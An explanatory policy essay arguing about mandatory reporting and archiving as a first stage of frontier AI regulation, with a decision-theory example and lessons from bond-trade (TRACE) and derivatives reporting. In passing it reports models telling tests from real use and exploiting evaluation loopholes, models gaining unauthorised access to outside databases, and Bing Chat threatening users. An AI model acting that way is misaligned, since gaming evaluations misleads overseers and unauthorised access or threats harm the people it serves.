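# Reporting and Archiving Before Rulemaking as a First Stage of Frontier AI Oversight

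## What reporting first means, and why finance is the test case

Reporting-first oversight is a proposal for regulating advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in stages. A government would first require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to report certain facts to a public authority. The authority would archive the reports for officials and approved researchers to study. Lawmakers would later write binding safety rules based on what the archive showed.

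The proposal responds to what the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by an international panel of experts, calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to serious harm. A reporting duty is meant to shorten the wait for evidence. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) give this rationale for SB 53, California's frontier AI law, which they regard as a first step in US oversight.

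The proposal has four parts:

1. A duty to report. The law obliges every developer above a set threshold to submit reports, and penalises those who stay silent or report falsely.
2. A list of what developers report: their training runs, their evaluations, and incidents in which a model caused serious harm or nearly did.
3. An archive. The authority keeps the reports for good and in a consistent form, so that an analyst can set this year's against those of five years ago.
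4. Access for researchers. Approved people outside government can analyse the archive, under conditions that protect secrets.

### Training runs, evaluations and incidents

An AI model is a very large set of numbers. During training, a cluster of specialised chips processes an enormous amount of data and adjusts those numbers until the model performs well. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, divides training into two stages. Pretraining teaches the model the patterns in text, and developers track progress with a figure called loss, which falls as the model gets better at compressing text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and honest assistant. Kaplan, chief science officer at the AI company Anthropic, published the company's loss curve after its competitor OpenAI published its own, and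 said that laboratories rarely share such data.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations. One chip performing 10^15 operations per second would take about 3,200 years to reach that total, so a developer using 100,000 of them would reach it in less than twelve days. Compute appeals to lawmakers because developers can estimate it before training starts, and because more of it has generally produced more capable models. But it is still a rough guide to capability, since according to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier.

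A developer knows a good deal about a training run before it begins. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists the expected start and end dates, the expected compute, a description of the data, the location and owner of the computing cluster, the security measures, and the capability level that the developer predicts. It also lists who will test the model and how many weeks they will have. Several of these items can be checked against one another. Compute, data and capability tend to rise together in fairly regular proportions, so a report of a huge run with modest expected capability would be a reason to question the developer.

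An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. One evaluation from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, is "The Last Ones", a simulated computer network that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to break through. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, no model completed it until the testers allowed a budget of at least 30 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A later reader could learn very little from an archived "fail" without knowing the budget.

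Incidents are the least settled category. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) includes deaths and serious injuries, damage to critical infrastructure, environmental harm and cybersecurity incidents, as well as near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. When the paper was written, the volunteer-run AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports, but these concerned tangible harms from systems in use, and nobody was systematically collecting near misses.

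### Two proposals from 2024

Most of the four parts were in print by the end of 2024, before California passed SB 53. Kolt and nine co-authors, from universities, research institutes and Google DeepMind, published their framework in April of that year. They wanted reporting to make people aware of risks, push developers towards better safety practice, and give policymakers enough visibility to write sensible rules. They left open whether reporting should be voluntary or compulsory. For a voluntary scheme, they suggested anonymised reports and a bond that developers would pay in advance and earn back by taking part in good faith. For a compulsory one, they suggested penalties for misreporting, funding for the agencies that receive the reports, and safe harbours, which protect a company from liability arising from its own disclosures.

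Their most durable contribution is probably the distinction between reporting to government and publishing. Under what they call differential disclosure, only government would receive the details of a training run, such as the model's architecture, compute and data. Evaluation results, incidents and safeguards would also go to outside experts and to other developers that contributed reports of their own. Developers would not have to make any of this public. Belfield makes a similar distinction within the single topic of security. A company might state publicly that its security meets its commitments, but tell only its home government what level of security it has reached and how.

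A reporting-first regime can therefore be strict about submission and cautious about publication. Researchers would see more than the public and less than officials, and the regime's designers must decide how much. Under the division Kolt and colleagues proposed, outside experts could study incidents but could not relate them to the compute or data behind the model, although that is one of the analyses for which an archive would be most useful.

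The second proposal, *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), came in September 2024 and called for national databases in which developers would have to register each frontier model before releasing it. Developers would report the model's size, training compute, data, general architecture, hardware, security standards and evaluation results, and would confirm or update the entry twice a year. Companies that failed to register would pay a percentage of their annual turnover, and businesses that used a frontier model would have to check that it was registered. The proposal drew on older registers of drugs, chemicals and nuclear materials.

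It also expressly left out licensing and mandatory standards. McKernon and colleagues argued that evaluations, laboratory security and incident reporting were all still immature in 2024, so binding rules would enforce behaviour whose consequences nobody understood well. They denied that the registry was a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but the uses they foresaw for it included licensing systems, audits and compulsory off-switches. A developer could fairly read that list as a forecast. Reporting before rulemaking only makes sense if rules remain possible, and a company that expects its reports to lead to rules has a reason to report as little as it can.

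### What the proposal excludes, and its rivals

In a reporting-first regime, developers' early duties are mainly to report. They may also have to support that reporting by keeping records, correcting errors and answering follow-up questions. Existing criminal and liability law still applies, and a government could add a narrow rule against a danger it already understands. The early duties do not include general requirements on how companies build, test or release their models.

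Evaluations are hard to place on either side of this boundary. If the law requires developers to report only the tests they choose to run, a company that runs none has nothing to report, and Kolt and colleagues warned that a duty to disclose results could discourage rigorous testing. If the law also requires the tests, it becomes a rule about testing. The proposal as defined here covers only the tests developers choose to run, despite this weakness.

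The mildest alternative to reporting first is voluntary disclosure, which already exists. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to be publicly transparent about how they assess risk, with exceptions for sensitive information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates computing power. Such disclosure is quick and needs no statute, but the company decides what to measure and what to withhold. Companies can withhold evidence even when they give outsiders unusually deep access. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the non-profit evaluator METR examined internal evidence at Anthropic and freely published its broadest conclusions about risk. But Anthropic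 redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but it is a much weaker reason to keep it from a government archive.

Two other rivals, mandatory standards and licensing, would impose binding duties from the start. McKernon and colleagues define mandatory standards as requirements on how companies conduct an activity, which an authority can enforce after the product is on sale. Licensing determines who may carry on the activity and takes effect before release. Registration also comes before release, but however alarming a complete and truthful entry is, the registrar cannot block the launch as a licensing authority could. People who expect severe harm soon will see that as the proposal's main defect.

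The last alternative is for the national government to take no action, leaving the matter to companies, courts and, in a federation, the states. Its supporters, like advocates of reporting first, fear premature rules, but the two groups disagree over whether collecting information now is worth the burden. A government could use an archive to show that some feared harm is rare and needs no rule, which would be difficult to establish without one.

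### Bond dealers, derivatives and trade repositories

Governments have tried compulsory reporting on a large scale in finance, and two markets matter most here. The first is the market for corporate bonds, which are loans to companies that investors can resell. Investors mostly trade these bonds with dealers rather than on a public exchange. A dealer quotes a price at which it will buy and a higher one at which it will sell, and keeps the difference, called the bid-ask spread. *Transparency and the Corporate Bond Market* (Bessembinder and Maxwell, 2008) recounts that for decades dealers gave quotes mostly by telephone and only to professionals, and nobody published the prices of completed trades. In July 2002, US dealers had to start reporting their trades to a system called TRACE, now run by FINRA, the body that oversees US brokerage firms. According to FINRA's *What Is TRACE and How Can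 It Help Me?*, firms have 15 minutes to report a corporate bond trade, and TRACE publishes the data as soon as it receives them.

The second market is in over-the-counter (OTC) derivatives. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a currency or a borrower's solvency, and "over-the-counter" means that two parties negotiate it privately. In a credit default swap, one party pays a regular fee and the other promises to compensate it if a named borrower defaults. Each party depends on the other to pay. According to the Financial Stability Board's *Implementing OTC Derivatives Market Reforms* (2010), outstanding contracts had a face value of over $625 trillion at the end of 2009. Face value is the sum on which the parties calculate payments, and it far exceeds what they stand to lose. A small number of dealers dominated the market and traded heavily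 with one another, so the failure of one could bring down others.

A trade repository is a central database to which the parties report these contracts. The Bank of England's *Trade Repository (TR) Data Collections* describes how firms in Britain report their derivatives trades every day and repositories collate the reports for the financial authorities. The regulator sees individual transactions but the public does not, so trade repositories are a closer model than TRACE for an AI archive that holds commercial secrets.

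### Why governments demanded the reports

Before 2008 no authority had such a database for derivatives. A US law passed in 2000 had barred both federal and state governments from regulating the OTC market. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for the US government, reported in 2011 that the insurer AIG had sold vast amounts of default protection on mortgage securities without having to set reserves aside. The government rescued AIG because it feared that the company's collapse would spread losses through the world's financial system. A month before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still trying to find out what exposures Lehman's derivatives had created. The commission concluded that millions of contracts between major institutions were "unseen and unknown", and that this added to the panic.

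In September 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, met in Pittsburgh and agreed that "OTC derivative contracts should be reported to trade repositories." The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among these countries, then recommended that market participants report every OTC derivatives trade, in formats that would let authorities add up the data worldwide. The Board expected authorities to use the data to find weaknesses in the financial system and develop "better-informed" policies, which is close to the reasoning behind an AI archive.

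The crisis only partly supports that reasoning. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that regulators had "ample power in many arenas" and did not use it. It also said that the decline in mortgage lending standards was no secret. Better records would have helped the officials who were asking about Lehman, but would have done less for officials who already had the warnings and ignored them.

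### What finance can test

Finance makes a useful comparison because reporting was compulsory for whole classes of firms, so the record includes more than companies would have revealed voluntarily. TRACE has also run for more than 24 years. Because reporting began on known dates in markets that had been opaque, economists could measure what changed. Bessembinder and Maxwell found that investors paid substantially smaller spreads after TRACE began, while dealers cut jobs and pay. Academics have used the data widely enough that FINRA keeps a public list of their work, *TRACE Independent Academic Studies*.

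The comparison is imperfect because bond trades are small, standard and frequent, while training runs are none of these. The G20 also did not put reporting first in the strict sense. In the same Pittsburgh statement, it called for central clearing, trading on organised platforms and higher capital requirements, so derivatives reporting arrived as part of a package of binding rules. The financial record is therefore more direct evidence of how well compulsory reporting works than of whether reporting should come before rules.

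A requirement to report does not ensure that regulators can use the data. Six years after the Pittsburgh summit, the Financial Stability Board (2015) found comprehensive reporting in place in most of its member jurisdictions, but regulators still needed to do more work before they could use the data effectively. This raises three questions for anyone who wants to copy the method for AI: what did the financial mandates achieve, where did they fail, and how long did they take to produce records that officials could use?

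## The theory of learning before making rules

A government that asks for reports before making rules is betting that what it learns will improve the rules enough to justify the delay. Decision theorists call this improvement the value of information, which is the result a decision-maker can expect after learning something minus the result it can expect without learning it. Reports have no value in this sense if they could not change the government's choice of rule.

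### Why a government might wait

Early rules may address the wrong danger. In 2010 a company announced what its chief executive called the first life form "out of a computer". Congress held a hearing, and commentators worried that hobbyists would soon be engineering pathogens at home. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, recall that the feared disasters did not happen, and that most of the hobbyists were still learning basic biotechnology. One false alarm is weak evidence about whether the next warning will be wrong, but it illustrates how badly people can misjudge the risks of a new technology.

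Early rules may also be hard to repeal. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a forum post, tells a fictional story about a safety researcher who worries about a danger that the official checks miss. Her manager reminds her that her job is to get the model past those checks. Everyone knows the checks are out of date, but nobody has begun to change them. Obsolete rules could plausibly draw real safety staff away from current dangers in the same way.

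Governor Gavin Newsom requested *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding AI safety bill. The report found that technical decisions from the internet's early years persisted even as risks emerged. But it concluded that policymakers should use the early period to build safety in, so the internet example counts against doing nothing as well as against making rules hastily.

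Developers also know far more about their models than regulators do, and an official who writes a detailed testing rule without that knowledge is largely guessing.

The "evidence dilemma" is the conflict between these reasons for waiting and the danger of doing so. Bommasani and colleagues took the phrase from an earlier edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which warned that a sudden leap in capabilities could make some harms impossible to reduce. To address the dilemma, they propose policies that generate evidence: public transparency, access for outside researchers, and a system for reporting adverse events. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a summary of what AI researchers agree on, likewise states that reporting by frontier developers would greatly help research.

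Bommasani and colleagues want policymakers to use simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, alongside records of actual damage. People can predict that a nuclear weapon would do great harm, for example, without watching one explode. An archive fits this broad view of evidence only if it includes evaluations and near misses. If it held only harmful incidents, the government would in effect be waiting for accidents.

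The approach is called "trust but verify". As Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53, trust means that companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, because they hold much of the expertise. Verification means that public bodies can check the companies' claims. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation doubts that the law achieves verification. Its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also say that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

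### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a government must choose between two rules for frontier models, only one of which suits the real risk. The correct rule is worth 100 points to society and the wrong one costs 40. Without reports, officials have an even chance of choosing correctly, so a rule made now has an expected value of:

0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 40 = 30

Good reports raise the chance of choosing correctly to 80%:

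0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 40 = 72

The reports therefore add 42 points, but each year of waiting subtracts 10. After *t* years the value of waiting is 72 − 10*t*, which exceeds the 30 points from guessing at the start only while *t* is below 4.2. A government that decides after three years ends up with 42 points, and one that takes five years ends up with 22, less than if it had guessed. If the government learns nothing from the reports, the chance stays at 50% and any delay leaves it worse off than guessing at the start.

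The next table changes one assumption, the chance of choosing correctly after reading the reports.

| Chance of choosing the correct rule | Expected value before the cost of waiting | Longest wait that pays |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | None |
| 60% | 44 | 1.4 years |
| 70% | 58 | 2.8 years |
| 80% | 72 | 4.2 years |
| 90% | 86 | 5.6 years |

Each extra percentage point of accuracy justifies about seven more weeks of waiting. Reports with just 60% accuracy can still be worth having, but only if the government collects them, analyses them and passes a rule in less than a year and a half. Six years after the G20's Pittsburgh summit, regulators still could not use derivatives data effectively. That delay would be too long in every row of the table, though a lower annual cost would make it easier to justify.

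### What the argument needs

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, helps distinguish reporting from doing nothing. A company that runs a pilot learns, at limited cost, how the technology works in its own business, and can still decide against full adoption. A company that only waits has the same choice, but without that knowledge. Reporting first is closer to a pilot. According to the study, a staged decision preserves a real option only if the decision-maker has a credible right to act later, limited losses in the meantime, and a meaningful choice at the end.

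A government needs usable data, and even an honest report can mislead officials. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. If a company accurately reports a test that missed a dangerous capability, the archive will make the model look safer than it is. With enough of these reports, officials might make worse decisions than they would by guessing.

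Someone also has to analyse the reports. The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, supports SB 53 in *California's AI law works by staying narrow* because the law starts with disclosure, but warns of "bureaucratic sludge". Large developers must send the state quarterly summaries of their risk assessments even when nothing has changed, and officials will learn little from them unless the state studies them. Staff with the right skills are scarce. Guha and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of AI PhD graduates went into US public service in 2022.

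The harm that occurs while a government waits to make rules must be bearable. Environmental economists have studied a similar problem. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (2023) weighs the irreversible spending a regulation requires against the irreversible damage it would prevent. In a climate model in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best when knowledge grows fast and the climate changes slowly, while acting early is better when knowledge grows slowly and a tipping point may be close.

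The worked example assumes a steady loss of 10 points a year, which leaves out sudden catastrophe. If there is also a 2% yearly chance of a 1,000-point disaster that either rule would prevent, the expected loss from waiting rises to 30 points a year. The longest worthwhile wait then falls from 4.2 years to 1.4, and at a 5% yearly chance it is about eight months. Much of the disagreement over reporting first is probably about that percentage, which nobody can measure well. Some of the lesser harms have already occurred. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note that models have gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

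Lastly, the government needs the power and the will to act on what it learns. A Hoover Institution paper describes the US administration's attempts to override state AI laws. In June 2026 the president issued an order creating a voluntary system for companies to share models with federal evaluators. The order expressly gave no authority for mandatory licensing. If lawmakers in the example have only an even chance of acting on the reports, the expected value after reporting halves from 72 to 36, and waiting is worthwhile for only about seven months. Below a 42% chance, waiting is never worthwhile, even before counting the harm that continues if lawmakers do nothing.

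### Calls for evidence as a form of delay

Industries facing regulation have often asked for more evidence in order to postpone it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. It prints three similar quotations without their sources and invites readers to guess where each came from. One is from a doctor's testimony on tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one from a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing California's AI bill. The similarity doesn't show whether today's doubts about AI are justified, because a sincere sceptic would use the same words as a company trying to delay regulation.

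Casper and colleagues also criticise a 2024 article by Bommasani and sixteen others, which argued that highly committal policies should require strong evidence of risk. They report that five of the seventeen had company ties that the article did not list. Those ties are a reason to read the article with care, but they do not refute it. Bommasani later became a lead writer of the California Report, which recommends that governments start generating evidence.

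Their stronger argument is that the existing evidence is skewed, partly because companies choose what to reveal. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published an account of their causes. A good record can also be misleading. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

Casper and colleagues respond by dividing regulation into two types. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, while process regulation limits how they do it. In food, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that thin evidence may justify postponing substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, which help produce the missing evidence.

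Casper and colleagues make an argument close to the case for reporting first. Their list of fifteen policy goals includes model registration, records of computing power and incident reporting, but it goes further than the proposal considered here by also having governments require internal and independent risk assessments. They point out that lawyers commonly advise companies not to write dangers down, in case the documents later reach a court. This is why they want the documentation itself to be compulsory. The lawyers' advice adds to the problem Kolt and colleagues raised, that requiring companies only to disclose results can discourage them from testing.

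A deadline would be the simplest protection against endless delay. Lawmakers could set a date by which they must vote on binding rules, and specify findings that would trigger an earlier vote. Companies that wanted only to stall would have little reason to support such a timetable.

### Whether the reports would teach anything

Guha and colleagues doubt that governments can get useful reports. They distinguish disclosure, which informs the public, from registration, which informs the government. An archive is closer to registration, but it has many of the problems they find in both.

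Some of the facts officials might request do not exist. US guidelines for assessing algorithms ask developers to outline a project's potential impacts, which they may be unable to foresee. Researchers also have no agreed measure of how well people can interpret a model's workings. Registration criteria also may not track risk. A model that starts below a capability threshold can cross it later, after its developer trains it further, finds a better way to prompt it or connects it to other software.

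The US government has struggled even to list its own AI systems. A 2020 executive order told federal agencies to publish inventories of how they used AI. At most half of the agencies that demonstrably used AI did so, and Customs and Border Protection initially left out its facial recognition system. An earlier inventory had taken about thirty Stanford students more than a year. A frontier AI registry would be easier to compile in one respect, because it would cover a few large companies rather than hundreds of offices with different definitions of AI. But those companies have stronger commercial reasons to withhold information.

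Even complete reports are of little use if nobody can check them. Guha and colleagues compare AI disclosures with food labels. In 1994 a federal audit office concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 nutrition labels would depend largely on the food industry, because regulators sampled so few themselves.

Supporters of disclosure prefer to cite company reporting to investors. *Govern AI Like a Market, Not a Messiah* proposes that oversight of AI begin with the disclosure system that Congress created after the 1929 stock crash. But Guha and colleagues explain that skeptics attribute much of that system's success to shareholders, who can sue over false statements, and to analysts, who turn technical filings into signals that ordinary investors understand. A confidential AI archive would have no shareholders reading it and few analysts, so officials and approved researchers would have to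 do most of the checking.

These are serious objections to a badly designed regime, but Guha and colleagues do not reject reporting. They expect that people would learn much more about AI's harms from reports of adverse events, like those the Food and Drug Administration collects on medicines. Six of the eleven authors later worked on the California Report. The objections suggest asking developers for facts they already have (such as computing power, test results and incidents), being sceptical of forecasts, and paying for verification from the start.

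### Reporting duties that grow or become obsolete

A reporting duty is itself a rule, so lawmakers may find it as hard to remove as any other, and it may expand. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a path in which companies first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually need approval before starting a run. A duty to share safety tests could similarly develop into a government decision on whether to allow a model's release. Belfield favours this progression and expects the early institutions to create pressure to close loopholes.

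Casper and colleagues answer the slippery-slope worry by arguing that reports do not make later rules inevitable, because people would still have to read the information and be persuaded by it. They add that a democratic society should not need protection from its own knowledge. This argument is convincing if legislators vote on each new step, but less so if they let an agency extend the duties on its own authority.

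A reporting duty can also become outdated as the technology changes. Reason Foundation warns that fixed computing thresholds become less meaningful as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency doubles every 16 months, the historical rate it gives, a developer could match a model's capability four years later with one-eighth of the computation. The archive would then miss some powerful models while still collecting reports on weaker, less efficient ones.

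Lawmakers might do better to keep a small core of reporting permanent, and let the threshold and the individual questions expire unless they renew them, than to put an expiry date on the whole duty. An archive becomes more useful as its records accumulate, and if the duty lapsed, nobody could fill the gap later.

### Provisional rules as another way to learn

A government can also learn by adopting a binding rule for a limited period. Officials would see how companies respond and how much compliance costs, which they could not learn from reports alone. The rule might also reduce harm in the meantime.

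Suppose the worked example includes a provisional rule that prevents the yearly harm of 10 if it is correct, but leaves that harm in place and adds 4 in needless costs if it is wrong. With an even chance of either, the expected loss is 7 a year instead of 10. If officials learn as much as they would from reports alone, they can justify spending six years learning instead of 4.2. The advantage disappears if a wrong rule adds 10 or more a year. Evidence gathered under a rule can also be ambiguous, since a year without accidents might mean that the rule worked or that the danger was small.

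*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) argues formally for binding limits that change as knowledge grows. In its model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody is sure which. People learn about it by scaling it up and by letting time pass. Scaling up is irreversible, while waiting delays the benefits. A firm controls the pace, knows at least as much as the regulator, and is more willing to gamble than society would be, because it gains disproportionately from success or does not bear all the harm from failure.

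They prove that an adjustable cap on the technology's scale gives the regulator the best worst-case result. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it were in charge of the technology and had only its own information. The firm may go more slowly but not faster. Because the firm is otherwise inclined to take more risk, it holds back only when its private information or the prospect of learning more makes caution worthwhile, and society benefits from that caution too. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this cap is also the only policy that both provides this guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it later.

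This proof also covers reporting with no cap, which cannot offer a better guarantee. That is a real challenge to a phase without binding rules. But the model assumes that the regulator can observe the technology's scale and enforce the cap without cost. A real government would need reports to observe the scale and a capable agency to enforce the cap, so the result supports combining reports with an early limit more than it supports dropping reports.

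In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose a less rigid form of early regulation. Governments would start with binding principles, such as a requirement that frontier systems be safe and secure, and replace some of them with specific rules over time. Regulators and outside experts would closely examine how companies complied. Schuett and colleagues share most of the premises of reporting first, namely that risks are poorly understood, safety practices are immature, and regulators lack information. They add that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. The proposal's weakness is that judging practices still takes expertise. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that regulators have little of it and want governments to build it urgently.

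The choice between reports alone and provisional rules depends heavily on whether expiry dates work. If lawmakers reliably let failed rules lapse, a mistaken early rule does limited damage and the case for waiting is much weaker. If they renew rules out of habit, a provisional rule chosen on poor evidence is likely to become permanent, and in the example such a rule is worth 30 points.

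## Phased experiments with bond trade reporting

US regulators introduced TRACE, the reporting system for corporate bonds, in stages and kept the option to stop. From 1 July 2002 dealers had to report their trades in every eligible bond, but at first the public could see only a small part of this data. Regulators made the rest public over the next two and a half years. Because regulators already had reports on bonds whose prices were not yet public, economists could later measure what happened when those prices were published.

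### How the phases worked

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, reviewed bond pricing in the late 1990s. According to *The Effects of Mandatory Transparency in Financial Market Design* (Asquith, Covert and Pathak, 2013), the SEC then asked the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which became FINRA in 2007, for a system to collect and publish prices, a database for supervising the market, and a surveillance programme to catch misconduct. TRACE was therefore meant to serve officials as well as investors.

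Dealers worried most about publication. A dealer that buys a large block of bonds has to resell it, and buyers who can see what it paid will bargain harder. Dealers warned that they would therefore hold fewer bonds and that the market would become less liquid, making it harder for investors to trade quickly at a fair price. The worry was greatest for risky bonds that seldom trade, so the NASD began with large, safe issues. Lewis and Schwert (2021), in *The Effects of Transparency on OTC Market-Making*, add that the phased approach would have let the NASD abandon the programme if serious problems appeared.

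Rating agencies grade bonds by the risk that the borrower will default, from AAA at the top to D at the bottom. Bonds in the BBB band or above are investment grade, and those below are called high-yield because they pay more interest to make up for the risk.

| Start of publication | Bonds affected | Number of bonds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2002 | Investment-grade issues of at least $1 billion, plus 50 high-yield bonds | 520 in all by the end of 2002 |
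| 3 March 2003 | Issues of at least $100 million rated A- or higher | About 4,650 in all |
| 14 April 2003 | BBB bonds chosen for a study | 120 |
| 1 October 2004 | Nearly all remaining investment-grade bonds | 9,558 more |
| 7 February 2005 | Nearly all remaining high-yield bonds | 3,016 more |

By the last date, the public could see about 99% of trades, but it still saw less than the regulator did. TRACE withheld the exact size of trades above $5 million in investment-grade bonds and $1 million in high-yield bonds, showing the public only that they had exceeded those caps. It also delayed publishing some large trades in seldom-traded high-yield bonds by two or four business days. An AI archive could likewise give officials exact figures immediately and give the public rounded or delayed ones.

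### Comparing published and unpublished bonds

Economists estimate the effect of dissemination, the public release of reported trades, with a method called difference-in-differences. They measure the change in bonds whose trades became public and subtract the change over the same months in bonds whose dissemination status stayed the same. Comparing a bond only before and after dissemination would be misleading, because interest rates and much else were changing at the same time.

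The cleanest example is the experiment that Goldstein, Hotchkiss and Sirri designed for the NASD, described in *Transparency and Liquidity* (2006). They paired 180 BBB bond issues by industry, age, time to maturity and trading frequency, then picked one issue from each of the 90 pairs at random. TRACE began publishing trades in the chosen issues in April 2003. Dealers still reported trades in the other issues, but TRACE did not publish them. The table shows the average number of individual bonds traded per day in each issue.

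| | Before April 2003 | After April 2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published issues | 3,379 | 2,359 | −1,020 |
| Matched unpublished issues | 2,695 | 1,767 | −928 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −92 |

Trading fell by 30% in the published issues, but it fell almost as much in the unpublished ones, and the remaining difference of 92 is small enough to be chance. Without the unpublished issues for comparison, the whole drop could have been mistaken for an effect of dissemination.

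The method assumes that both groups would have moved in parallel without dissemination. Random selection makes this assumption easy to believe here. In the main phases, the NASD chose bonds by size and rating, so researchers had to compare large, safe issues with smaller or riskier ones. Their results therefore depend more on the assumption.

### What happened to trading costs

Investors paid less to trade most of the BBB bonds whose trades were newly published. Goldstein and colleagues measured the gap between what a dealer paid one customer for a bond and what it charged the next. On trades of 101 to 250 bonds, this gap narrowed by 22 or 38 cents per $100 of face value more than it did in the comparison bonds, depending on the estimation method. That would save an investor $440 or $760 on a $200,000 trade. They found no clear gain on the largest trades, probably because big institutions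 already knew the going price.

The experiment also included 30 thinly traded bonds, and publishing their trades had no detectable effect on the cost of trading them. The most recent price of such a bond could be days or weeks old, so seeing it may not have helped investors much. The result also did not support the fear that publishing trades would make these bonds more expensive to trade.

Edwards, Harris and Piwowar (2007), in *Corporate Bond Market Transaction Costs and Transparency*, reached a similar conclusion from a nearly complete record of trades. Costs were lower for bonds whose trades were published, and they dropped when publication began. In an earlier draft, *Corporate Bond Market Transparency and Transaction Costs* (2004), they put the saving at roughly 0.05% of the amount traded. Investors had traded about $2 trillion of bonds without publication in 2003, so publishing all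 trades would save them at least $1 billion a year. Two of the three were SEC economists, and the third had been the SEC's chief economist. Their study is close to what supporters of an AI archive hope for, because it used confidential reports to estimate what a rule would achieve. But the SEC had approved publication for nearly all bonds in September 2004, and their first draft is dated a month later.

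These studies could not cover the last two phases, but Asquith and colleagues did so in a 2019 revision of their paper, using data that identified each dealer by an anonymous code. They looked for round trips, in which a dealer bought a quantity of a bond and sold the same quantity within seven days, and compared their average cost in the 90 days before and after each phase began. The average round trip cost $1,301 before dissemination, which reduced that by $241, or 18.5%. In the last phase, which covered the riskiest bonds, dissemination reduced an average cost of $4,030 by $924, or 22.9%.

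The 18.5% figure gives large trades more weight, because the same price change is worth more dollars on a large trade. Costs fell by 4.9% when measured by the price of each bond. Both figures are statistically significant, but the smaller one is a better guide to how much prices changed.

Asquith and colleagues estimate the total saving at $605 million a year. They applied the average saving to all 22.6 million trades in their data, although only about 35% of trades belonged to round trips and they had no estimate for the first phase. A second calculation, phase by phase, gave $538 million. They regard most of the saving as a transfer from dealers to customers, so the net gain to society is smaller.

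Dealers may have lost less than that suggests. Lewis and Schwert found that dealers' average profits on bond trades fell by about 24%, but their risk fell by a similar proportion. Once prices were public, dealers traded with more partners and could pass on unwanted bonds more easily. They were also less likely to lose money to better-informed customers.

Companies that issue bonds also seem to have gained. In *Secondary Market Transparency and Corporate Bond Issuing Costs*, Brugler, Comerton-Forde and Martin (2022) associate TRACE with a 14-basis-point fall in the extra interest investors demanded on a typical new bond.

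The benefits may not carry over to every market. Meli, Todorova and Diaz (2024) found in *Rethinking Transparency* that transparency raised trading costs in European corporate bonds. They work for Barclays, which deals in bonds and so has an interest in the answer, but their explanation is plausible. When holding bonds is expensive, dealers who fear revealing their positions may stop buying for themselves and instead look for a buyer on the customer's behalf.

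### Whether risky bonds traded less

Asquith and colleagues report that the number of trades fell by 71.1% in the last phase of TRACE, and that nearly all of the fall was in trades under $100,000. The total value traded did not change significantly. Supporters of TRACE had instead expected cheaper trading to bring in small investors.

The 71.1% figure is much less reliable than the findings on cost. Before dissemination, these bonds traded an average of 0.332 times a day, or about once every three trading days. Afterwards they traded 0.315 times a day, a drop of only 5%. The rest of the estimated effect comes from the comparison bonds, which traded more over the same months. Some of those were the giant issues of the first phase, which had traded more than 15 times a day when TRACE began. If a bond like that trades 2% more often, that adds 0.3 trades a day, more than the whole estimated effect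 of 0.236.

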